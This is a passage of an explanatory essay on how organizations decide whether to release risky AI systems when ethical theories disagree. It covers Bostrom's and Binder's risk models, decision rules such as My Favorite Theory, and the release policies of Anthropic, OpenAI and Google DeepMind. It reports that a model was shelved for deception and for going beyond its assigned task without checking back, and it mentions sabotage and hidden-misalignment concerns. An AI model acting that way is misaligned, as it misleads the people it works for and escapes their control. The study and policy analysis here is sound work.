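# How an organization should decide whether to release a risky AI system when ethical theories disagree

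## The release decision and why ethical theories disagree about it

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which ethical theory is right, rather than about what will happen. An organization can face it when deciding whether to release an artificial intelligence (AI) system that could bring wide benefits but also carries some risk of catastrophe. The organization may be the company that built the system, a regulator with the power to stop it, or a review board. Its staff may agree on the test results and on how likely each outcome is, but still disagree about whether release would be right, because some may focus on the total of benefits and harms and others on the rights of the people who would bear the danger. Further testing cannot settle this disagreement, and delaying the decision until it is settled means withholding the system in the meantime.

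According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Catholic theologians argued in the seventeenth century about how to act under moral uncertainty. The Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while the Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question in the late twentieth century and have since proposed a range of answers. The simplest is to act on the theory one finds most credible. Other proposals average the theories' verdicts, or treat the theories as voters or as parties to a bargain. Some critics reject all such formulas and prefer to weigh the moral reasons by judgment, or ask whether the people at risk could accept the decision.

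### Empirical and moral uncertainty

Empirical uncertainty is uncertainty about what will happen, such as how likely a released system is to cause a catastrophe. The standard way to handle it in decision theory is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100. Drug A then scores 90, while B and C each score 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs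 would do better.

Moral uncertainty arises when someone is unsure of the three values used in the calculation, or doubts that right and wrong depend on adding up values at all. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe a government considering a carbon tax. Its members know that the tax would make people now alive poorer, slow climate change, and leave future people better off on balance. They still do not know what they ought to do, because they do not know how to weigh the interests of future people against those of present people. Many real decisions involve uncertainty about the facts as well as moral uncertainty. The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, gives the example of the COVID-19 lockdowns. Governments did not know how well closing schools and shops would work, and they also had to decide how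 much weight to give individual liberty against the greatest good of the greatest number.

Most of the vocabulary for discussing such cases comes from MacAskill and colleagues. A decision-maker's credence in an ethical theory is how strongly they believe the theory is right, on a scale from 0 to 1. A theory (or framework) can be a complete system like utilitarianism or a position on a single contested question, such as whether killing is worse than letting die. An option's choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for choosing it are according to one theory. An option can therefore have high choiceworthiness on one theory and low on another, even when the facts are the same.

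Theories differ in how much information they give about choiceworthiness. An ordinal theory only ranks the options. If it puts A above B and B above C, the scores 3, 2 and 1 represent it as well as 100, 2 and 1 do, because only the order matters. A cardinal theory also measures how much better one option is than another. If its scores for three options are 100, 80 and 0, the step from the worst option to the middle one is four times as large as the step from the middle one to the best. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change that ratio. Some theories give less than a full ranking, because they treat certain values as impossible to compare. The difference between ordinal and cardinal theories matters later, because a rule that averages scores needs cardinal theories, whereas a voting rule can use rankings alone.

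### What counting only present people implies

Careful people can reach very different conclusions about the same risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is at one end of the range. In it, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on threats to human survival, asks when it would be worth launching superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds human abilities. He adopts a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people who already exist count, and he measures those interests mainly in years of life.

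His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. Without superintelligence the average person has about 40 years left, which is global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07%. At that rate life expectancy is 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

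(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success brought only 60 years of life in place of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom also allows for a change in the quality of life: were those 60 years twice as good as life today, the limit would rise again to 67%.

These figures concern superintelligence and depend on the size of its expected benefit. An ordinary AI product offers nothing close to 1,400 years of life. By the same arithmetic, a system that added one month to average life expectancy would justify at most about a 0.2% risk of killing everyone. A developer therefore cannot use the 97% figure to justify its next release, even if it shares all of Bostrom's values.

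The 97% figure also applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching, which few organizations face. The tolerable risk is much lower in Bostrom's basic timing model, where the launch can wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, launching becomes better than waiting once the risk is down to about 19%, so a project that starts at 50% should wait a little over nine years. Launching at 19% is better than waiting longer because people keep dying during the delay, at a rate he assumes to be 2.5% a year.

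The best launch date also depends on moral choices within the person-affecting view. According to Bostrom, giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Treating a life as essentially complete at about 70 favors a much later launch, because the young then have a great deal to lose and the old have little to gain. Bostrom rejects this second idea on moral grounds, so someone who found his argument unconvincing could accept all his data and still reach a different date.

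Bostrom does not offer the result as an overall verdict. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* explicitly avoids recommending any particular policy and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. Replying to critics of the version posted on the online forum LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He suggested it could be one "caucus in a 'moral parliament'", meaning one group in an imagined assembly of ethical theories.

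### The same risk on other theories

On an impersonal view, people who do not yet exist count too, including those who will exist only if humanity survives. The loss from extinction then includes every later generation, whereas a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny part of a future that might last millions of years or more. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that on this view even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction, a result from his earlier work.

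A model by Damon Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, makes it possible to see how much of the disagreement is moral. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Binder asks which deployment date gives humanity the best chance of surviving to realize its potential. Waiting makes the AI system safer, but it leaves humanity open to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, against which the system could have helped. If the yearly chance of extinction from those other dangers is *d*, and the AI risk shrinks at a yearly rate *r*, the time to deploy comes when the AI risk has fallen to

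*d* / (*d* + *r*).

With *d* at 0.1% and *r* at 10%, Binder's illustrative values, that is about 1%.

The formula behind Bostrom's 19% has almost the same form as Binder's. They differ mainly in how they measure the harm of waiting. Bostrom's model uses the rate at which individuals die, 2.5% a year, and Binder's uses the rate at which the species might die out. Both rates are factual estimates, and a person could accept both. Which one an organization should use is a moral question, because it depends on whether the death of everyone is bad only for the people who die. The choice changes the acceptable risk by a factor of nearly twenty.

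The impersonal view still permits some risk. In Binder's model, a constant background danger would end humanity sooner or later, so deploying eventually becomes the better bet, no matter how dangerous the system is. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble. The model also suggests that a government or company concerned for its own survival rather than humanity's will take larger risks, because any single actor faces greater threats than the whole species does.

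In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks what chance of human extinction would be acceptable for a commercial release such as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about to launch when he wrote in August 2025. Even one in a million seems high to him. With 8 billion people alive, that chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers an awful lot for a single technical product. Counting the 10 quadrillion people who might live on Earth in the future, a figure he takes from Bostrom's earlier writings, raises the expected toll to 10 billion. Häggström does not think these figures prove that the release is wrong, because multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss is a disputed procedure. Taken literally, it would rule out even crossing the street, which has some minute chance of setting off a global disaster. He gives the 8,000 deaths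 serious weight but does not treat them as decisive, and he considers the argument from future generations an impractical detour when people now alive are in danger.

Häggström's other calculation concerns repeated releases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development, and has put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against using such a number as the limit for each release, because a developer that may accept 2% for one model may presumably accept it for the next, and so may its competitors. Humanity's chance of surviving *n* such releases is 0.98ⁿ, which falls to about 49% after 35 releases.

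That figure assumes that the danger from each release is independent of the others. If the danger came mostly from a flaw common to all such systems, surviving the early releases would be evidence that later ones were safer, and the total risk would grow more slowly. Either way, a limit on the risk of each release does not limit the risk of the whole series. An organization that thinks 2% is the most humanity should ever accept has to divide that 2% among its future models and those of its rivals, so the limit for any one release must be far lower.

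Häggström and Bostrom disagree more about how to judge the risk from advanced AI than about how large it is. Häggström puts the present risk in double-digit percentages and finds that wholly unacceptable, while Bostrom's go/no-go model recommends launching at such a risk. Häggström's later response to Bostrom, *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the analysis leaves out future generations, measures people's well-being while largely ignoring what they want, and does not address consent. Correcting Bostrom's estimates would not meet any of these objections, because each concerns what ought to enter the calculation or whether a calculation is enough. A critic in the LessWrong discussion complained more bluntly that the choice of ethical framework trivially determines the answer. The complaint has force, but it applies equally to a model that counts only the survival of the species. An organization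 cannot avoid the problem by picking a neutral framework, because every framework that gives an answer already assumes a position on questions like these.

### Criteria of acceptable risk

Researchers who study the ethics of risk have met the same difficulty with power plants, chemicals and medicines. Van de Poel collects the principles they have proposed for judging when one party may expose another to a risk. The main ones come to four:

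- Net benefit: the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. A stricter version adds that no other way of reaching the same end would do better.
- Consent: the people at risk have agreed to it voluntarily, after learning what the risks and benefits are.
- Rights: the risk does not take away the freedom or autonomy of the people who bear it, or leave them subject to someone else's arbitrary power.
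- A fair system of risk-taking: the risk belongs to a social practice that distributes risks equitably and works to the advantage of each person exposed. This principle comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson.

A further proposal asks whether the damage could be reversed, repaired or compensated if things went wrong.

Releasing a powerful AI system can pass some of these tests and fail others. A cheap and useful model with a remote chance of causing a catastrophe may easily pass the test of net benefit, but it fails the test of consent because most of the people it endangers will never have heard of the release. It also fails the test of reversibility if the catastrophe is extinction. Whether it passes Hansson's test depends on who receives the benefits, and on whether those who receive few of them gain in other ways from the practice of allowing such releases.

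Institutions cannot avoid the conflict with a simple rule such as a ban on exposing anyone to a grave risk without consent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Any criminal justice system will sometimes imprison innocent people, and any government that permits a new technology with even slight pollution or a slight danger of accidents exposes many people to risk, often with near certainty that some of them will suffer serious harm. A fixed ceiling on the probability of ever harming an innocent person fails for the same reason, because large systems eventually exceed it. A ceiling on each separate act is too weak, because a series of acts that each stay below it can add up to a risk far above it, as Häggström's 35 releases illustrate. A view that gives rights a central place therefore has to distinguish between degrees of risk and allow that one option may respect people's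 rights better than another without respecting them perfectly.

### The release case

An invented example with fixed numbers makes the decision rules easier to compare. A developer has finished testing a new AI system that would bring large benefits in medicine, research and everyday work but carries a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe. Everyone involved accepts the same estimates of the benefits and the risk, so their remaining disagreement is moral. The developer can release the system to the public in full, release it in stages to users it has vetted, or withhold it.

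The organization divides its credence among three ethical views. On the present-welfare view, the expected welfare of people now alive is what matters. On the risk-rights view, nobody may impose a grave risk on others without their consent. On the long-term view, avoiding an irreversible catastrophe comes before other aims, because of everything that could follow if humanity survives. The table gives the organization's credence in each view and the choiceworthiness of each option under that view.

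| Ethical view | Credence | Full release | Staged release | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-welfare | 0.40 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Risk-rights | 0.35 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Long-term | 0.25 | 0 | 70 | 100 |

The scores already account for the empirical uncertainty. Full release scores 100 on the present-welfare view because, in this example, the expected benefits to living people exceed the expected harm. If the system were more dangerous or less useful, the same view could favor withholding. Staged release scores 80 because hospitals, laboratories and other vetted users would deliver most of the benefits, though somewhat more slowly. Withholding scores 0 because it gives up all the benefits.

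On the risk-rights view, full release exposes the whole public to a danger that almost nobody has accepted. Staged release is much better because the vetted users have agreed to take part and the developer can better limit the danger to others. It still scores well below 100 because bystanders have not agreed to the risk. On the long-term view, staged release scores 70 because the developer can watch how the system behaves and withdraw it before a fault does permanent damage. Withholding scores higher because staged release still carries some chance of catastrophe.

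All three views are cardinal, and the table places them on a single scale from 0 to 100, which assumes that ten points on one view count for as much as ten points on another. Some philosophers deny that such a common scale exists. The credences are also stipulated, and a real organization would need a way to arrive at them.

The risk-rights and long-term views rank the options in the same order but for different reasons, so new facts would affect them differently. If the public gave informed consent to a full release, the main objection on the risk-rights view would disappear, but the danger on the long-term view would be unchanged. A reliable way to shut the system down after release would do more to change the long-term scores. It would also lower the risk to bystanders, but they still would not have consented to the release.

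## How AI developers decide on releases today

Leading AI developers have written policies for choices like the one in the release case. Each company tests a new model for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises to take certain precautions once a model has them. The companies wrote these policies themselves and can rewrite them, although laws in California and the European Union (EU) now address some of the same issues. The policies differ in who makes the final decision and in how much a developer may relax its standards when its competitors have weaker ones.

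### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic gave up that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

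The policy lists four abilities that call for stronger precautions:

- Known weapons: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
- Novel weapons: the model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to develop a new weapon of this kind.
- Sabotage: people rely on the model heavily and give it enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
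- Automated research: the model can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

For known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep filters that block dangerous requests and controls on who may bypass them. For the industry, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Someone then has to judge whether the argument is strong enough. Anthropic says AI is changing too fast for it to set the tests in advance, and concedes that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

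The threshold for automated AI research is more exact. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if all three of these conditions hold: it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, automation is a plausible main cause, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if the effective resources behind a model normally grew by a factor of 9 in a year, they would instead grow by a factor of 81.

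On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on the models it expects to build. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop, but the company must get an outside review of any risk report on such a model if the public version omits important information. Crossing it can also activate promises that depend on what competitors are doing.

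Anthropic's experts draft these risk reports every three to six months and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees how the policy is carried out, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Neither body has to approve an ordinary decision beforehand, but the trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers have 30 days to publish their comments, so Anthropic may release the system before the comments appear.

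### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High level if it could make existing routes to such harm more dangerous, and the Critical level if it could create entirely new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a model at the High level, and a model at the Critical level also requires safeguards during development.

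At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, then decides and may accept whatever risk remains. A board committee oversees the process, and the full board has the stated power to reverse any release decision. Anthropic's policy gives its board a formal vote only in special cases.

Under the 2025 framework, a high rating no longer prevents OpenAI from releasing a model if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the new structure more sensible but objects that the sections on safeguards mostly leave out how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Without a required level of confidence, the critic argues,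 the framework is not much of a commitment.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first time it had applied the highest rating. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model that month with stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI was already revising the framework by then.

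### Google DeepMind and the European code

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar design. The company defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and the framework also addresses models that might undermine human control. Regular tests are meant to give warning before a model reaches a level. Once it does, staff must prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the precautions have made the risk manageable, and an internal governance body must judge the case adequate before general release. Google DeepMind recommends some of its measures to the whole industry because they achieve much less if only one developer adopts them.

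The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, those that could cause what the law calls systemic risk. A company that signs it must define in advance how it will decide whether each such risk is acceptable. It normally does this by setting measurable levels of risk, at least one of which the model has not yet reached, and it must leave a safety margin. The company may develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model.

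In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law. The code requires a company to set a risk limit and justify it, but lets the company choose the limit. Two signatories with different ethical views could therefore set different limits for the same danger and both comply.

### Limits and weighing

These rules take two different approaches to a dangerous release. One is to set a fixed limit, which works like a moral constraint. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the company's commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Under such a rule, the developer must delay a model that exceeds the limit, however many patients it might help. The European code has the same form.

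Anthropic's current policy relies more on weighing benefits against risks. Each risk report must explain whether and why the company believes that "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits". In the policy's introduction, the company describes its aim as ensuring that, from the perspective of the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". This is close to van de Poel's principle of net benefit. It differs from his principle of consent because the policy includes no step for asking the people who face the danger whether they consent, and they may not be the people who receive the benefits.

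Setting a fixed limit on risk and weighing benefits against harms overlap in practice. Whoever sets a limit may choose it by weighing benefits against harms, and a company that weighs benefits can still refuse to consider any release above a certain risk. The two approaches differ when a model turns out to be much more useful than expected, because only a developer that weighs benefits then has a reason to tolerate more danger.

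Anthropic's documents address the factual questions in detail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the case about misaligned models into eight claims, including that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if it occurred. Better evidence for these claims would reduce the empirical uncertainty, but it would not settle how much benefit justifies the remaining danger. In the release case, someone who held the present-welfare view could answer the policy's question by finding that the benefits of a full release justified its risks, and someone who held the long-term view could answer it by finding that they did not.

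Neither the three companies' frameworks nor the European code mentions disagreement between ethical theories. OpenAI came closer in its November 30, 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, which describes looking at AI development through "three overlapping lenses: commercial, national, and human". These lenses show which interests a decision should take into account, but a utilitarian and a defender of individual rights could use all three and still disagree about a release.

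### Absolute and relative risk

A model's absolute risk is the chance that it will contribute to a catastrophe with its safeguards in place. Its relative risk, which companies usually call marginal risk, is how much its release raises the chance of a catastrophe, given what other developers are doing.

Suppose a new model has a 0.5% chance each year of enabling a catastrophic attack, and the developer will accept at most 0.1%. The model fails an absolute test, so the developer must withhold it. Now suppose rivals already offer equally dangerous models, and nine out of ten potential attackers would use one of those if the new model were unavailable. Releasing the new model then adds only about 0.05 percentage points of risk, so it passes a relative test with the same limit. But every rival can make the same calculation about its own model, so all the models pass. The public then faces a risk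 of about 0.5%, which would disappear if all the developers withdrew their models.

Anthropic defends taking rivals into account on the grounds that the public cares about the total risk. It argues in its policy that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the argument more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the company was founded on the idea that it could make the whole industry safer than it would otherwise be, partly because competitors copy practices that attract employees and customers.

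This argument supports a release only if the release would lower the total risk. A well-guarded model may draw ordinary customers away from a careless rival, but someone looking for help with a weapon can still go to the rival. The argument is also stronger under some ethical views than others. If only the outcome matters, it makes sense to compare the world with the release to the world without it. On the risk-rights view, people have not agreed to a danger just because another company would have imposed it anyway.

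OpenAI also has a relative test, a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar protections (reported in *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to first confirm that the danger in the world has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards on the more protective side.

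Anthropic's policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a decision to go ahead if the risk from the industry as a whole is high and a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision. The company must also acknowledge when it considers a model dangerous in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

Other clauses make Anthropic's duties stricter depending on what its competitors do. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon catch up, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic promises to delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race in which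 some competitors are careless. Anthropic commits only to "strongly consider" a pause in that situation, when pressure to release would probably be strongest.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz identifies flexibility as the new policy's basic principle and argues that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic can answer that the old promise might have made the world more dangerous. A consequentialist could accept this answer if it also accounted for the damage to trust in such promises, but someone who thinks promises bind even when breaking them would do some good would need a further reason.

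### Release decisions in 2026

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Observers had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

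The decision looks more like applying a limit than weighing risks against benefits. Jain's reported reasons concern the model's behavior and do not mention what customers would lose. They also do not fit neatly into the three kinds of ability that the Preparedness Framework tracks, because deception is a tendency rather than an ability. Jain's "bar" therefore seems to have been partly a matter of judgment. OpenAI has not published how much deception it would have accepted, or said whether greater benefits could have changed the decision.

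The cancellation does not show which ethical view prevailed. A present-welfare view could support it if a deceptive model was likely to harm its users, and so could a long-term view that treated deception as an early sign of losing control. A purely commercial calculation could also lead to the same decision, because customers may not want a model that exceeds its instructions. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a training run that uses reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Such a rule would apply well before a decision about release.

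Anthropic also chose to slow down in November, though news organizations described the step differently. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described a delay in training. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a report that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The two steps are compatible but have different effects. A pause in releases withholds the benefits of models that may already exist, while a delay in training postpones both the benefits of a new model and the dangers of building and testing it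 inside the company.

Amodei gives several kinds of reasons for slowing AI development without stopping it. He wants to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, he expects great benefits for medicine and for people in poverty, and he believes that safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to doubt that safe development is possible. He rejects the comparison of AI development to a dice roll with fixed odds, because developers can change the odds. That is a good reason to look for safer ways of releasing a system, such as the staged release in the release case. But a developer must still decide how much risk to accept after it has made the system as safe as it can.

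Some releases are irreversible. Once others have copied a model's published weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, the developer can no longer withdraw the model or control who uses it. Suppose a developer tries to limit misuse by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data before it publishes the weights. This lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, but the developer's previous model scored 35%.

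Whether the removal makes the release safe enough depends partly on the comparison, because the published model is less dangerous than an unfiltered version of the same model but far better at hacking than the previous model. The developer wanted a lower score to limit misuse, but that aim doesn't explain why 80% is low enough for a release that nobody can undo. It also doesn't explain how the developer weighed the risk of attacks against the model's value to people who defend computer systems, who need many of the same skills.

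## Acting on one theory alone

A developer that cannot decide how much danger is acceptable in a release could follow only the ethical theory it finds most credible. Philosophers call this rule My Favorite Theory. In the version Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended in 2014, an option is acceptable if some theory permits it and the decision-maker finds no other theory more credible. Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people already behave this way, calling themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and trying to live accordingly.

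The main advantage of this rule is that it doesn't require comparing values across theories. In the release case, an organization can decide without the common scale, using only its credence in each theory and the leading theory's ranking of the options. Its decisions are also easier to explain. If a company releases a system because the expected benefits to living people exceed the expected harms, it can publish its estimates for critics to check. If it had combined three theories, it would also have to defend how it combined them.

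In the release case, the present-welfare view has the highest credence, 0.40, so the rule selects full release. It does so even though the organization has a combined credence of 0.60 in views that rank full release worst, and staged release would lose only 20 points on the present-welfare view.

The rule can never select staged release, whatever the credences, because none of the three views ranks it first. Staged release is like drug A, the safe but imperfect choice in Jackson's example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes that example to refute the idea that one should do whatever is most likely to be objectively right. A defender of My Favorite Theory can agree that the idea fails when the uncertainty is about drugs but deny that it fails when the uncertainty is about ethics. Jill can compare a cure with a death on a single scale of value, but different ethical theories may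 not share such a scale.

### Counting theories

Suppose the staff notice that the present-welfare view covers two positions, one that counts every gain in welfare equally and one that gives extra weight to gains for the worst off. They find the two equally plausible, so each gets a credence of 0.20, and both still rank full release first. The risk-rights view, at 0.35, now has the highest credence, so the rule selects withholding, even though nobody has learned anything new about the system or lost confidence that the welfare of living people is what matters. Supporters of release could respond by halving the other two views as well. Each half of the risk-rights view would get 0.175 and each half of the remaining view 0.125, so the two present-welfare positions would again have the highest credences.

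Gustafsson and Torpman proposed a criterion that stops people from changing the result by relabeling the views. Two theories count as versions of the same theory only if the decision-maker is certain it will never face a choice on which they disagree. A developer that expects to make many decisions will probably face one on which the two present-welfare variants disagree, such as whether clinics in poor countries should get access first. The variants therefore count as separate theories, and the developer should withhold the system.

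It also makes the result depend on what unrelated decisions the decision-maker expects to face. Suppose a government appoints a board to rule on this one system and then dissolve. Because the risk-rights and long-term views both favor withholding, this board treats them as versions of one theory with a credence of 0.60, and it withholds the system. A permanent board with the same evidence and credences would expect the two views to disagree eventually, so it would count them separately, as in the original table, and choose full release.

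MacAskill's counterexample to the criterion is a person who is nearly certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, but unsure how much more. To use invented numbers, the person might have 5% credence in utilitarianism and divide the other 95% equally among 50 versions of prioritarianism, giving each 1.9%. Utilitarianism is then the person's favorite theory, so under the rule they act on it even when what it recommends is wrong according to all 50 versions of prioritarianism.

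Gustafsson replies that the objection must rest on one of two assumptions. The first is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, but following that rival rule can lead someone through a cycle of choices that leaves them worse off. The second is that the 50 versions belong together, but then there is a proper way to group theories, and My Favorite Theory can adopt it. The reply to the second assumption is fair, but an organization cannot use it until someone states how to group theories.

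One attempt, from Christian Tarsney, is to combine theories whose content allows their values to be compared, and then follow the group with the most credence. This would probably reunite the present-welfare variants. The long-term view might join them if it also measures human welfare and differs only over whose welfare counts. That larger group would favor staged release, which has a weighted score of 49.5 on the table's scale, compared with 40 for full release and 25 for withholding. The organization can therefore reach any of the three options, depending on how it groups its theories, without changing its ethical views.

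### Small differences and grave wrongs

My Favorite Theory also ignores how much is at stake on each theory. Suppose a board has 51% credence in a theory on which releasing a model today is very slightly better than waiting a week, because it saves some paperwork, and 49% credence in a theory on which releasing it today would gravely wrong the people it endangers. Under the rule, the board would release the model today, however small the saving or serious the wrong. This looks reckless in the same way as going without fire insurance because a fire is unlikely.

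The defenders reply that the objection assumes more is at stake on the second theory than on the first, which they deny. Ethical theories rarely provide a way to weigh their values against those of other theories, so any such comparison may be arbitrary. If it is, the board knows only that a slightly more credible theory favors release and a slightly less credible one opposes it. This reply is consistent but hard to accept. The first theory treats a week's paperwork as trivial compared with other things it values, and the second ranks this wrong among the worst. The defenders have to hold that even these facts give the board no reason to wait.

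Gustafsson has since abandoned the rule because of a problem that does not depend on comparing theories. His example can be adapted to a board with equal credence in two theories. The board will soon read an argument that raises its credence in one of them to 0.6, but the board doesn't know which one. It will then handle either project A or project B, with equal probability. Each project has a cautious option and a bold option. The cautious option scores 6 on both theories. The bold option scores 7 on the first theory and 1 on the second in project A, and the reverse in project B.

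Under My Favorite Theory, the board takes the bold option whenever the newly favored theory ranks it first. Suppose the first theory is true. There is then a 0.6 chance that the argument supports it, and the board scores 7 on project A or 6 on project B, an average of 6.5. There is a 0.4 chance that the argument supports the second theory, and the board scores 6 or 1, an average of 3.5. The overall expectation is

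0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5.3,

whereas always choosing the cautious option gives 6. The result is the same if the second theory is true. The board can therefore know in advance that following its favorite theory will have a worse expected result by the standards of whichever theory is correct.

The board could avoid this by choosing a plan at the outset and keeping to it. Gustafsson objects that it would then have to disregard the new argument, and that its first meeting has no special authority over later ones. He finds the same problem in several other rules that avoid comparing theories, including voting by rank. He concludes that maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which weights each theory's scores by credence and adds them, may still be the best approach even if the exchange rates between theories are partly arbitrary, provided they stay fixed. He also leaves open whether it is irrational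 to have credence in more than one theory, but admits that this wouldn't help an uncertain person choose one.

### Whether moral uncertainty matters at all

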